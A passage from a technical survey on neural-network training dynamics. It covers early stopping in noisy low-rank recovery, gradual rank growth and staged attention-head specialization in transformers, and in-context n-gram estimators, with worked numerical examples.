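Liu, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for three-dimensional arrays, which include matrices as a special case, in *The Power of Small Initialization in Noisy Low-Tubal-Rank Tensor Recovery*. Their error bound holds at every late enough time if the fitted rank equals the true rank, but only around a time that grows as ln(1/α) if the fitted rank is larger. This is because the spare components stay tiny while the network learns the signal and later grow by fitting noise.

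Their main theorem bounds the error at its low point, and a simulation shows the later rise. In the simulation, they fitted a rank-four model to a 20 × 20 × 3 array of rank two. With small initial weights, the error fell to that of a model with the correct rank, then gradually climbed to that of a standard method that starts from a rough estimate of the answer.

Wind (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Makes Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing Robust to Perturbations*, extended the noisy guarantees to matrices that need not be symmetric. The proof treats noise as a small disturbance to every training step. Its error bound is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with the starting weights and one proportional to the disturbance, so beyond a certain point, smaller starting weights don't improve accuracy. The proof also works for moderately small starting weights, whereas the one by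 Ding and colleagues needs extremely small ones.

### Stopping while the solution is good

To keep the accurate solution, one has to stop training in time or save the weights along the way. The true matrix isn't available for comparison, so the usual way to find the most accurate solution is to hold some measurements out of training. With random measurements like those in these simulations, the expected squared error on a held-out measurement is the noise variance plus the squared error against the true matrix. The noise variance stays the same during training, so the held-out loss is lowest at about the time the solution is most accurate.

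Ding and colleagues proved that choosing the step with the lowest held-out loss gives an error of the same order as their bound, if there are enough held-out measurements. In their tests on 50 × 50 matrices, with 900 measurements for training and 100 held out, the chosen solutions were about as accurate as the best ones along the path. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, holding out less than 5 percent of the data could make the choice unreliable, while holding out too much left too little for training.

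The best time to stop training is later when the data are cleaner. For the single-layer network in the earlier example, it is ln(1 + 9/0.34), or about 3.3, where 9/0.34 is the signal-to-noise ratio. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyzes shallow linear networks more broadly and also finds that the best stopping time grows roughly logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio.

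Early stopping also works for some deep nonlinear networks. Deep image prior restores a picture by training a deep network to reproduce a corrupted copy of it. If training goes on too long, the network reproduces the corruption too. Ding and colleagues held out 10 percent of the pixels and picked the version with the lowest loss on those pixels. For a picture with Gaussian noise, this version scored 30.15 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, close to the best score during training, 30.20. Training on all the pixels would have raised the best score to 30.68. The experiment shows that the network fits the picture before the noise, but it doesn't test whether the good version lies near a saddle.

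### Two neurons and a noisy target

Maleknia and Sato studied overfitting in a network with only four weights and no biases:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x).

The target function is 2 tanh(x), which a single neuron can compute. The experiment used 100 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. A network was trained on them for two million steps of gradient descent, once with exact labels and once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the labels.

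The early stages of training were nearly identical with exact and noisy labels. The weights first approached a region where the network computes the same function as a smaller network, and the loss stayed on a plateau. They then moved to a region where the network nearly reproduces the target, and changed slowly there. With exact labels, the training error later fell again as the network converged to the target, but with noisy labels the error stayed flat near the optimum, and the weights eventually moved to a solution that fits the noise.

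The training error looks flat because overfitting can barely lower it in such a small network. When the network computes the target exactly, its training loss is half the average squared noise, about 0.02. By the usual rule for least squares, four weights can fit roughly 4 percent of the squared noise in 100 points, which would lower the loss by less than 0.001.

Noise also changes whether the weights can stay at the optimum. With exact labels, any weights that compute 2 tanh(x) give zero loss, so they are a global minimum and training can settle there. Now add noise ξᵢ to label i. At the same weights, a neuron with w = 1 has an output weight v for which the slope of the loss is

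∂L/∂v = −(1/n) Σ ξᵢ tanh(xᵢ).

This is zero only if the noise is exactly uncorrelated with tanh(x), which has probability zero. In this experiment, the slope would typically be about 0.01. The weights no longer stay at the optimum, but they leave it slowly.

Maleknia and Sato prove more generally that weights computing the target exactly are almost surely not critical points of the noisy loss. But they also conclude that these weights "become saddles" as soon as there is any noise. A saddle is by definition a critical point, so both statements can hold only if "saddle" here means a region near the optimum where training is slow.

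The evidence for that region is numerical. Besides the slow movement, they report two unstable directions along the plateau and typically one near the optimum. They call a direction unstable when the corresponding eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive. But positive eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian mark stable directions, so it is unclear how to interpret these counts.

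True saddles may lie close by. The best one-neuron fit to the noisy labels differs slightly from 2 tanh(x). Splitting its neuron in two, as Fukumizu and Amari did, gives a line of critical points for the two-neuron network. If the slow stretch is near a part of this line made of saddles, the network is moving from a one-neuron solution to a two-neuron one, as in other cases of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Maleknia and Sato count these points among the sources of plateaus, but leave open how their distance from the optimum depends on the noise.

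They also prove that, under certain conditions, the solution with the lowest training loss is unique, apart from swapping neurons or flipping signs. This proof does not rule out local minima, and some of the bias-free networks that Martinelli and colleagues trained got stuck in them. In the two-neuron experiment, all runs reached the same overfitted solution.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used a method from statistical physics to calculate the training dynamics of much larger two-layer networks. They also found that feature learning and overfitting happen on separate time scales, and that the test error does not keep falling. Late in training, the network enters a phase they call "feature unlearning". The name suggests that the network loses part of what it had learned, whereas in the matrix example it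 keeps the whole signal and adds noise to it.

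## Transformer weight changes grow in rank

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply weight matrices inside each attention head. In deep linear networks, such products led to learning one rank at a time, and something similar can happen in attention. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proved this in 2023 for a simplified transformer. It also found that the weight changes in ordinary transformers gradually gain rank, but this is weaker evidence for saddles than it may seem.

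### What an attention head computes

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each with its own vector. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses them to average the values. A fourth matrix maps this average back to the size of the token vectors. If the rows of X are the token vectors, then

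head(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V W_Oᵀ.

The four matrices affect the output only through two products. The query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the value-output product W_V W_Oᵀ determines what it passes on from them. Each attention layer sums the outputs of several heads.

### The theorem for diagonal weights

Suppose that all four matrices in each head are diagonal and that only the attention weights change during training. Each diagonal entry of the two products is then a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, as in a diagonal linear network. The output can be any smooth function of these entries, not just a linear one, so the theorem covers the softmax and any number of layers.

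Let gᵢ now be the rate at which the loss falls as uᵢvᵢ increases. As in the diagonal linear network, uᵢ² − vᵢ² never changes under gradient flow. The sum wᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ obeys dwᵢ/dt = gᵢwᵢ, so near a saddle, where gᵢ is almost constant, it grows or shrinks exponentially. If the sum shrinks, the difference uᵢ − vᵢ grows, because their product, uᵢ² − vᵢ², is constant.

Write the size of wᵢ as α^(bᵢ), so that bᵢ starts at about 1. With time in units of ln(1/α), bᵢ falls at rate gᵢ. The coordinate becomes active when the sum reaches an ordinary size, at bᵢ = 0, or when the difference does, at bᵢ = 2. This gives the time until active:

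- bᵢ/gᵢ if gᵢ is positive;
- (2 − bᵢ)/|gᵢ| if gᵢ is negative;
- infinite if gᵢ is zero.

The coordinate with the shortest time becomes active next. The active weights then settle at a new critical point, which changes every gᵢ, while each bᵢ continues from its current value. The thresholds are the same as for the diagonal linear network, with sᵢ = 1 − bᵢ.

The formula for a head also constrains the order of learning. While its value-output product is zero, a head outputs zero whatever it attends to, so every query-key coordinate has gᵢ = 0. The value-output weights, which determine what the head passes on, must therefore grow first. Until the query-key weights also grow, the head averages over all tokens.

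For example, suppose that two value-output coordinates start with rates 1 and 0.4, and a query-key coordinate starts with rate 0. The first value-output coordinate joins at time 1, when the second has b = 0.6 and the query-key coordinate still has b = 1. If the rates at the new saddle are 0.4 for the second value-output coordinate and 0.8 for the query-key coordinate, they take another 1.5 and 1.25 units of time to join. The query-key coordinate therefore joins next, at time 2.25, although it had not grown on the first plateau.

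By the theorem, as α → 0, the weights at any rescaled time between two jumps converge to the critical point for that stage. The length of each stage is proportional to ln(1/α) up to constant factors, while the length of a jump does not grow as α shrinks. At most one coordinate becomes active per stage, so only one product in one head can gain rank, and by at most one. Active coordinates may also drop out.

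The proof relies on several assumptions:

- At each stage, exactly one coordinate has the shortest time until active.
- Each visited critical point is a strict minimum among weight settings that change only the active coordinates.
- Small disturbances at the start of a jump do not change where the active weights settle.
- The architecture is smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows GELU, a smoothed version common in transformers.
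- The loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modeling, can violate this because the weights may keep growing.

Several assumptions in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* concern the training path, so one can't check them without following that path. Pesme and Flammarion needed only a mild condition on the data for the diagonal linear network. The transformer paper tested its assumptions on a single diagonal attention head trained to match another, using 1,000 random sequences of ten 50-dimensional tokens.

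As α shrank from 0.1 to 10⁻³², the stages separated and no coordinate dropped out. When the experimenters added noise to the active weights at five random times, the weights returned to their earlier values, as they should near a strict minimum. Noise at the start of a jump did not change the jump's endpoint either. These tests support the assumptions for one small head but not for a full transformer.

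### Rank growth in ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers have full matrices and do not start close to zero. The 2023 experiments therefore measured the stable rank, a smooth version of rank, of each product's change from its starting value.

In the experiments, vision transformers learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. All layers were trained with cross-entropy loss and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The weights started at their default scale.

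In all four cases, the stable rank of the changes rose gradually but stayed small compared with that of the starting products. The pattern was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank grew less. Vision transformers trained on the two CIFAR datasets with ordinary stochastic gradient descent showed similar growth.

The CIFAR models had six layers with eight heads each. Tokens had 512 dimensions, and each head worked with 128. A change was the difference of two products of rank at most 128, so its rank could have been as high as 256. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the experimenters multiplied all of this model's starting weights by different factors, except those in the initial mapping from image patches to tokens. Smaller starting weights made the separate components easier to see and led to changes of lower stable rank. Even at the default scale, the changes had low rank.

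The sweep's results fit the theory's emphasis on small starting weights. But the sweep measured rank, and a more direct test for saddles would have been to check whether plateaus lengthened in proportion to ln(1/α).

### Weights and weight changes can move in opposite directions

More recent studies often measure the rank of the weights themselves, which can fall while the rank of the change rises. For example, a random 2,048 × 2,048 matrix whose entries have variance 1/2,048 has a largest singular value of about 2 and a stable rank of about 512. Adding a rank-one change of strength 10 lowers the stable rank to about 21, because one singular value is now much larger than the rest. Adding four more changes of the same strength in perpendicular directions raises the matrix's stable rank to only about 25, while the stable rank of the total change goes from 1 to 5.

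This may explain part of the apparent disagreement between later measurements and the 2023 result. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention weights drops sharply early in language training and then levels off. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), Hang, Yao and colleagues compared two starting scales in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The stable rank began high and slowly declined with the standard scale, but fell steeply and then climbed with the smaller one.

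For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the starting weights in this comparison had a standard deviation of about 0.022 at the standard scale and 0.0005 at the smaller one. At the smaller scale, the learned part soon dominates the random part of the matrix, so the later rise in stable rank more closely reflects the rank of the weight change. This rise is evidence that rank can also grow step by step in larger language models, though stable rank alone can't show whether the weights pass near saddles.

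Hang and colleagues also found that normalization layers can hide the effect of small starting weights. These layers divide each token's vector by its typical size, after adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With small starting weights, the usual constant of 10⁻⁵ was larger than the variance of the vectors. Lowering it to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss of a 1.5-billion-weight model by about 0.038, but by only 0.001 at the standard starting scale. A sweep over starting scales in a normalized transformer may therefore underestimate how much the scale matters.

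Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compared ordinary training with five methods that save memory by restricting weights or updates to low rank. In language models with 60 to 350 million weights, ordinary training produced weights of higher rank than any of the five. The researchers also tracked the rank of updates between successive checkpoints, but not the rank of the total change since the start of training, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 finding.

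### Why rank growth is not proof of saddles

Rank can grow smoothly in a model without saddles. For example, a single-layer linear network that starts from zero weights and learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.1 has singular values 1 − e^(−t) and 1 − e^(−0.1t) at time t. The stable rank of the weight change is 1.01 at first, 1.40 at time 10 and 1.90 at time 30, and it approaches 2. The loss is convex and its only critical point is the minimum. The rank grows because the network learns the two directions at different speeds.

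*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, also lowers the stable rank by itself. The 2023 experiments used no weight decay, so it can't explain their result, but it could affect the rank of other trained models.

Sudden drops in the loss are not enough evidence either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that many attention heads can change gradually and still produce a sharp transition together. It also says the link between specialized attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. The 2023 experiments show that weight changes in ordinary transformers grow gradually in rank, but not whether the networks visit saddles as this happens.

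### Full matrices from small weights

Two recent analyses keep the softmax and the full matrices and start from tiny random weights. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. The value and feedforward weights grow first and line up along a single direction, while the query and key weights stay small. This is the same order as in the diagonal head.

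Once the other weights have almost stopped moving, the query and key weights obey

dW_Q/dt = F W_K, dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q,

where F depends on the data and the other weights. A two-layer linear network leaves the origin by similar equations. If F has a single largest singular value, the corresponding direction outgrows the rest, and both matrices become nearly rank one. In a two-layer model trained on WikiText, the query and key matrices collapsed in this way during a loss plateau. Chen and Luo assumed that the other weights settle near a critical point and supported this with experiments, but did not prove it.

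*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies an actual saddle in a similar model. Each token in its sequences either repeats the previous one, with a fixed probability, or is drawn from a fixed distribution in which one token is more common than the others. Starting from small weights, the network first approaches a critical point where it ignores the context and predicts each token according to its overall frequency. There, the only way to lower the loss is to change the query and key weights, which grow exponentially and become rank one. The head then focuses on the common token.

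This focus later fades because growing attention also changes the token vectors, which gradually spreads attention out again. Small differences between the rare tokens then open up a new direction, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues observed similar cycles on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Although this pattern inside the network rises and falls, it is not a transient capability by the working definition, because it is not a test score. The mathematical analysis treats each stage separately and uses experiments to connect some of them.

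### Linear attention learns principal components

Removing the softmax makes it possible to describe the intermediate solutions exactly. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model without softmax on a regression task that requires in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the input without changing the weights.

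Each input sequence contains N examples (xₙ, yₙ) with yₙ = w·xₙ, followed by a new vector x_q. The model has to predict w·x_q. The hidden vector w is different for every sequence, so memorizing any particular w doesn't help. The vectors x have D dimensions and covariance Λ, whose eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_D are the variances along the principal components e₁, …, e_D. The model uses the examples only through their average

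c = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ,

which is close to Λw when there are many examples.

The number of times the loss drops during training depends on whether the query and key weights are separate. Many theoretical studies merge them into one matrix U per head, so that head i adds vᵢ cᵀUᵢx_q to the prediction, where vᵢ is its value weight. The merged model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the D² products of entries of c and x_q. It has only one mode because it has only one output. Its only critical points are the saddle at zero and the global minima, and the loss drops once, after a plateau of length proportional to ln(1/α).

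In real transformers, the query and key weights are separate. In the simplest version, head i adds vᵢ(c·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q), with one key vector kᵢ and one query vector qᵢ. With at least D heads, the model can compute the same functions as before, but its critical points now implement 2^D different functions, one for each subset of the principal components. From small starting weights, the model visits only D + 1 of these functions, learning the components in order of decreasing variance.

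After learning m components from long sequences, the model predicts

(w·e₁)(e₁·x_q) + … + (w·e_m)(e_m·x_q).

This is principal component regression, which uses only the m directions along which the inputs vary most. The remaining loss is the sum of the unlearned eigenvalues, plus a correction for short sequences. In one simulation, the eigenvalues were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each sequence had 31 examples. The formula gives these losses, which matched the simulated plateaus and final loss:

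| Components learned | Loss with very long sequences | Loss with 31 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

During each drop, one head grows while the others stay nearly constant. Its key and query vectors align with the next component, and its value weight v obeys dv/dt ≈ λ²v² while it is small, where λ is that component's eigenvalue. A head that starts at size v₀ therefore takes about 1/(λ²v₀) time units to grow. With equal starting sizes, the network in the simulation would learn the four components at times in the ratio 1 : 1.8 : 4 : 16, so the later plateaus last longer.

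This delay depends on whether attention uses a softmax. With a softmax, a head whose query-key scores are all zero still averages the values, so the value-output weights can grow before the others. In linear attention, zero scores give zero output, so the value, key and query weights have to grow together. This makes the delay proportional to 1/α, as in the network with three equal weights, instead of ln(1/α).

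Zhang and colleagues proved which functions the model computes at the critical points, but their evidence for the order in which training visits those points comes from simulations and an approximation for the weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a special case in which the query and key matrices start as the same small multiple of the identity. During training, these matrices only rescale the inputs along fixed principal directions, so full matrices behave like diagonal ones.

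Rank can also grow without a visible plateau in the loss when each head has several pairs of key and query vectors, because the pairs share one value weight. Once the first pair has made this weight large, the others grow faster. With eight components and four pairs per head, the loss had clear plateaus only when the model had learned zero or four components.

The main contrast remained in simulations that added the softmax back. The loss dropped abruptly once with merged weights and several times with separate weights, although it kept falling slowly between those drops instead of staying flat. In linear attention, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus until the loss declined smoothly from the beginning.

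The model keeps each component it has learned as it adds the next, though individual predictions can still overshoot, as in deep linear networks. The stages need not correspond to principal components. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), for example, attention heads learn to attend to earlier positions in the sequence one at a time.

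## Attention heads take in more of the context in steps

A transformer can first learn a rule that uses only the most recent tokens, and later learn to use older ones too. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion built a task where this happens in three stages, and tracked what each attention head does during training.

### A task with three groups of tokens

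The task has a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and each new token depends on the previous 12. These form three groups of four: recent tokens (1 to 4 positions back), middle tokens (5 to 8 back) and distant tokens (9 to 12 back). Each token is a vector with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. If x̄₁, x̄₂ and x̄₃ are the average vectors of the recent, middle and distant groups, the 50 candidates for the next token get the scores

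z = A₁x̄₁ + A₂x̄₂ + A₃x̄₃,

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the same for every sequence. They are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, multiplied by 28.9, 17 and 10 respectively. If the four tokens in a group are all different, the recent group typically moves a candidate's score up or down by about 2.0, the middle group by 1.2 and the distant group by 0.7.

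A one-layer transformer with three heads can represent this rule with one head per group. Each head attends equally to its group's four positions, and its value weights apply the group's matrix. Other solutions make the same predictions. In a version with only two positions, for example, one head could split its attention ⅔ to ⅓ and the other ⅓ to ⅔, with value matrices 2A₁ − A₂ and 2A₂ − A₁. Training still consistently converged to the solution with one group per head.

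All three heads began by attending equally to every position. By step 60, all three focused on the recent tokens, with a little attention left on the middle ones. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle tokens while two stayed on the recent ones. By step 1,000, each head attended to a different group of tokens. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive, because all heads learn the same pattern, and the second cooperative.

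### Tracking the visited solutions

To find out which function the network computes at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues compared its predictions with those of simpler predictors. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero only if p and q are equal, and it equals the average extra loss from predicting q when the next token follows p.

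Three reference predictors use the true formula, but one keeps only the recent group, another keeps the recent and middle groups, and the third keeps all three groups. The divergence from the recent-only predictor dips first and then rises. The divergence from the two-group predictor dips later and then also rises, while the divergence from the full predictor falls and stays low.

The best prediction from four tokens would be less confident than the truncated formula's, because the missing groups make the next token less certain. Yüksel and colleagues therefore also trained separate transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The main network approached these in the same order, which suggests that it learns each group's matrix together with its attention pattern.

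The divergence curve can rise even when the network keeps what it learned. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and the recent tokens put A's score 2 above B's. The recent-only predictor then gives A a probability of 0.88. If the middle tokens lower A's lead by 1, the probability falls to 0.73. The divergence from the recent-only predictor is 0.33 while the network still guesses evenly, 0 once it has learned the recent group, and 0.07 after it adds the middle group. The recent tokens still contribute 2 to A's lead after this last rise.

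A dip does not prove there is a saddle either. The single-layer linear network that learned one direction ten times faster than another has no saddles, but its squared distance from the map that copies only the fast direction falls from 1 to 0.05 by time 2, then rises back towards 1. The evidence for saddles is stronger in the attention task because the loss also falls in separate stages, and those stages change with the starting weights as they would if saddles caused them.

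### What changes the stages

The stages remained when Yüksel and colleagues removed the normalization, the residual connections and the feedforward layer, and merged the query and key matrices. In this minimal model, they set the initial value weights to zero and drew the initial attention weights from a small interval around zero. Learning was slower when the initial attention weights were smaller.

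When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the network learned the recent group and got no further. Its three heads were identical, so it stayed on the invariant manifold of equal units, where three heads can do no more than one. A small difference between the heads lets the network leave this manifold.

The stages also depend on how much the groups differ in importance. In the main experiment, the matrices differ in strength by a factor of 1.7 from one group to the next. With a factor of 1.3, the three stages remained but were less distinct. With equal strengths, there were only two stages. The network first learned one group, which was decided by chance differences between the heads, and then learned the other two at the same time.

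When the most distant tokens were the most important, the network learned them first, so the order does not depend on closeness. The stages were also generally easier to see in this case. They still appeared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay, and with fresh data at every step. They appeared in two-layer transformers too, although the first stage was less pronounced. When the groups overlapped, it was no longer clear which positions mattered most, and models with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders.

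### Less data, fewer stages

The main experiment used 9,000 training sequences. With fewer sequences, the network went through fewer stages before its loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Stopping training at that point gives a predictor that uses only the most important groups.

In a run with 600 sequences, the network attended to the recent and middle groups but gave very little weight to the distant one, even after the value matrices had begun to fit noise. The training set contained 12,000 tokens to predict, while the task's three matrices have 7,500 entries, so there was little data for learning the distant group, which is the weakest.

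As in matrix sensing with noise, early stopping keeps a solution that the network reaches before it overfits, but here that solution also leaves out part of the signal. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that early stopping may in effect set a suitable context length when data are scarce.

### A simpler task with proofs

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analyzed a regression task in which each group is a single position. The inputs x₁, …, x_T are independent random vectors with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, and the target is

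y = m₁B₁x₁ + m₂B₂x₂ + m₃B₃x₃ + noise.

The positions are numbered by importance, so the strengths satisfy m₁ > m₂ > m₃. The matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other when written out as long vectors. Head k has a value matrix V_k and puts attention s_kᵢ on position i. In total, the network multiplies xᵢ by the matrix

Pᵢ = Σ_k s_kᵢV_k.

Let Gᵢ be the correct matrix for position i, which is mᵢBᵢ for the first three positions and zero for the rest. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the loss is ½ Σᵢ ‖Gᵢ − Pᵢ‖² plus a constant for the noise. The stacked matrices Gᵢ form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and each head contributes the outer product of one matrix and one vector of attention weights. Training is therefore a tensor factorization problem, much as training a deep linear network is a matrix factorization problem.

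If the value matrices start at zero and attention starts uniform, the value matrices move first, towards a mixture of B₁, B₂ and B₃. Attention to position i then changes in proportion to mᵢ² minus the average of these squares over all positions. With 40 positions and strengths mᵢ of 2.89, 1.7 and 1, as in one simulation, attention to the first position initially grows about 3 times as fast as attention to the second and 12 times as fast as attention to the third. This holds for every head, so they all learn to attend to the first position.

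Yüksel and colleagues proved that h identical heads end up attending only to position 1, each with value matrix m₁B₁/h, if the start does not favor another position. Heads that differ by at most ε at the start stay close to the path of identical heads for a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The endpoint is a critical point where the h heads together compute what one head could, like the split copies of Fukumizu and Amari. In the simulation, the squared error without noise starts at 12.2. It would be 3.9 at this critical point, 1 with two positions learned, and 0 with all three. The softmax gives a position all the attention only if the attention scores are infinitely far apart, so the network approaches such a point without reaching it.

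The next stage begins when one head's value matrix takes on some of B₂ while the head still attends mostly to position 1. This adds an unwanted term, B₂x₁, to the output. The other heads cancel it by moving towards

(m₁B₁ − aV′)/(h − 1),

where V′ is the value matrix of the departing head and a is its attention to position 1. With three heads, a = 0.6 and one unit of B₂ in V′, each of the other two heads takes on −0.3 units of B₂. As the departing head's attention moves to position 2, a shrinks to zero and so does the correction. If the other heads adjust quickly enough, the network as a whole always multiplies x₁ by m₁B₁. One head stops contributing to the first solution, but the network keeps that solution.

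The theorem for this stage assumes that the other heads adjust instantly. Under that assumption, the departing head ends up attending only to position 2, with value matrix m₂B₂, if it already favors that position and has moved far enough for the loss to be below its value at the saddle. The head must also start with some attention on positions other than the first two, and it must never return to the first position. A similar theorem covers later heads if the earlier ones have already specialized perfectly.

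Together, these results don't prove the whole path from a random start, and they don't cover the transformer that predicts tokens. The evidence for that model is experimental. Its heads leave the shared pattern in the predicted order, and the value matrices of the remaining heads show the predicted negative corrections.

### Predictors that count tokens in the context

In the three-group task, the rule is the same for every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) earlier reported similar stages in a task where the rule changes from sequence to sequence. Each sequence comes from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one, so the network has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

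A k-gram estimator does this by finding earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens occurred and counting what came next. After the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, the estimators predict:

| Estimator | What it counts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram (k = 1) | all tokens | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| Bigram (k = 2) | tokens that followed A | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Trigram (k = 3) | tokens that followed B A | C 1 |

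The best strategy for predicting a Markov chain is close to the bigram estimator. Two-layer transformers first gave every token equal probability, then moved close to the unigram strategy, and after a long plateau switched quickly to the bigram strategy. Their KL divergence from the unigram strategy rose during the switch. When the next token depended on the previous two, the network went through four stages, the last of which used trigrams.

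Learning the unigram strategy first seems to slow learning of the bigram strategy. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains where all tokens are about equally common in the long run, so unigram counts carry almost no information. These networks learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. By contrast, in the staircase targets that Abbe and colleagues studied, learning a simple term first helped networks learn the harder term much faster.

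### In what sense these predictors are near-stationary

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explained why training might linger at an estimator that uses too little context. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer in which first-layer heads copy earlier tokens and the second layer finds places where the copied tokens match the end of the sequence. They built a k-gram estimator by switching off the heads that copy tokens from more than k − 1 positions back.

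The gradient at these weights is the average of the prediction error times the change in log-probabilities caused by a small change in the weights. In the limit they consider, this change in log-probabilities depends only on the chain and the last k − 1 tokens. Averaging over the older tokens therefore leaves only the gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction from those k − 1 tokens, which is zero for the k-gram estimator. The gradient is therefore zero, even though using a longer context would improve the predictions. The heads that are switched off stay off, like dead units, because their output weights and the second-layer weights applied to their outputs are both zero.

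The gradient is not exactly zero at any finite weights. If T is the length of the sequence and c scales the attention scores, its size is at most of order

√c · (squared error of the k-gram estimate) + T√c · e^(−c).

The first term comes from counting in a finite sequence and vanishes only as the sequences become infinitely long. The second comes from attention that is not perfectly focused. For T = 32, it is 0.48 at c = 5 and 0.005 at c = 10, up to a constant factor. The points are near-stationary in the sense that the gradient approaches zero as both T and c grow. The theorem doesn't show that these points are saddles, that training reaches them, or how training leaves them.

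Varre and colleagues trained the model on trigram sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five. Both first-layer heads started with uniform attention, then copied the previous token, and finally one switched to the token before that. Heads in the three-group task also learned a shared pattern before their patterns diverged. Each token appeared only about six times per sequence, so the plateaus occurred far from the infinite-length limit.

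Some language models trained on ordinary text follow a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a study of five GPT-2 training runs in which predictions came to resemble longer and longer n-grams. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial grammar used trigram statistics in their first stage. But *Position* (2026) points out that networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns are often frequent.

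### Does the network get worse at the simpler task?

Suppose a network trained on the three-group task is then tested on data where only the recent tokens matter, with A₁ unchanged. The recent-only predictor would be perfect on this data, but the final network would still add scores for the middle and distant tokens. Yüksel and colleagues did not run this test, but their KL curves suggest that the network would do worse on it at the end of training than after the first stage. The KL divergence from the recent-only predictor to the network is the network's extra loss when the next token follows that predictor, and this divergence rises after the first stage. The evidence is indirect because the contexts in their measurements came from the full task.

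Networks that count tokens in the context should have much less extra loss. If tokens are independent, the bigram estimator converges to the right probabilities, but it learns from fewer examples. With three equally common tokens and a sequence of 100, it uses about 33 tokens for each prediction, so by the usual approximation its extra loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the unigram estimator. Edelman and colleagues tracked the loss on sequences of independent tokens during training but did not comment on whether it rose.

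Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested for such a loss directly in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained image classifiers on real pictures and tested them on synthetic ones that matched only simple statistics of each class, such as the average and covariance of the pixels. The classifiers did well on the synthetic pictures early in training and worse later.

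Belrose and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models on text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies. During training, the loss on this text fell, rose and fell again to a new low. They attribute the final drop to in-context learning, which lets a model adapt to the simple statistics of the text in its context.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found no such rise. They trained a transformer to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and tested it on synthetic copies of the text that kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the loss was similar on all the copies. On the simplest copies it leveled off after about 60 passes and didn't noticeably rise, while on the more complex one it kept falling as the network learned more complex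 patterns.

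## In-context learning that appears and then fades

If a transformer's input contains labeled images followed by an unlabeled one, the network can label the last image in two ways. With in-context learning, it finds a similar image in the input and copies its label. With in-weights learning, it uses a label stored in its weights during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that transformers can acquire in-context learning and later lose it while the training loss keeps falling. This is the best-known measured case of a fading ability, but it is not clear that the in-context solution is a saddle.

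### The first measurements

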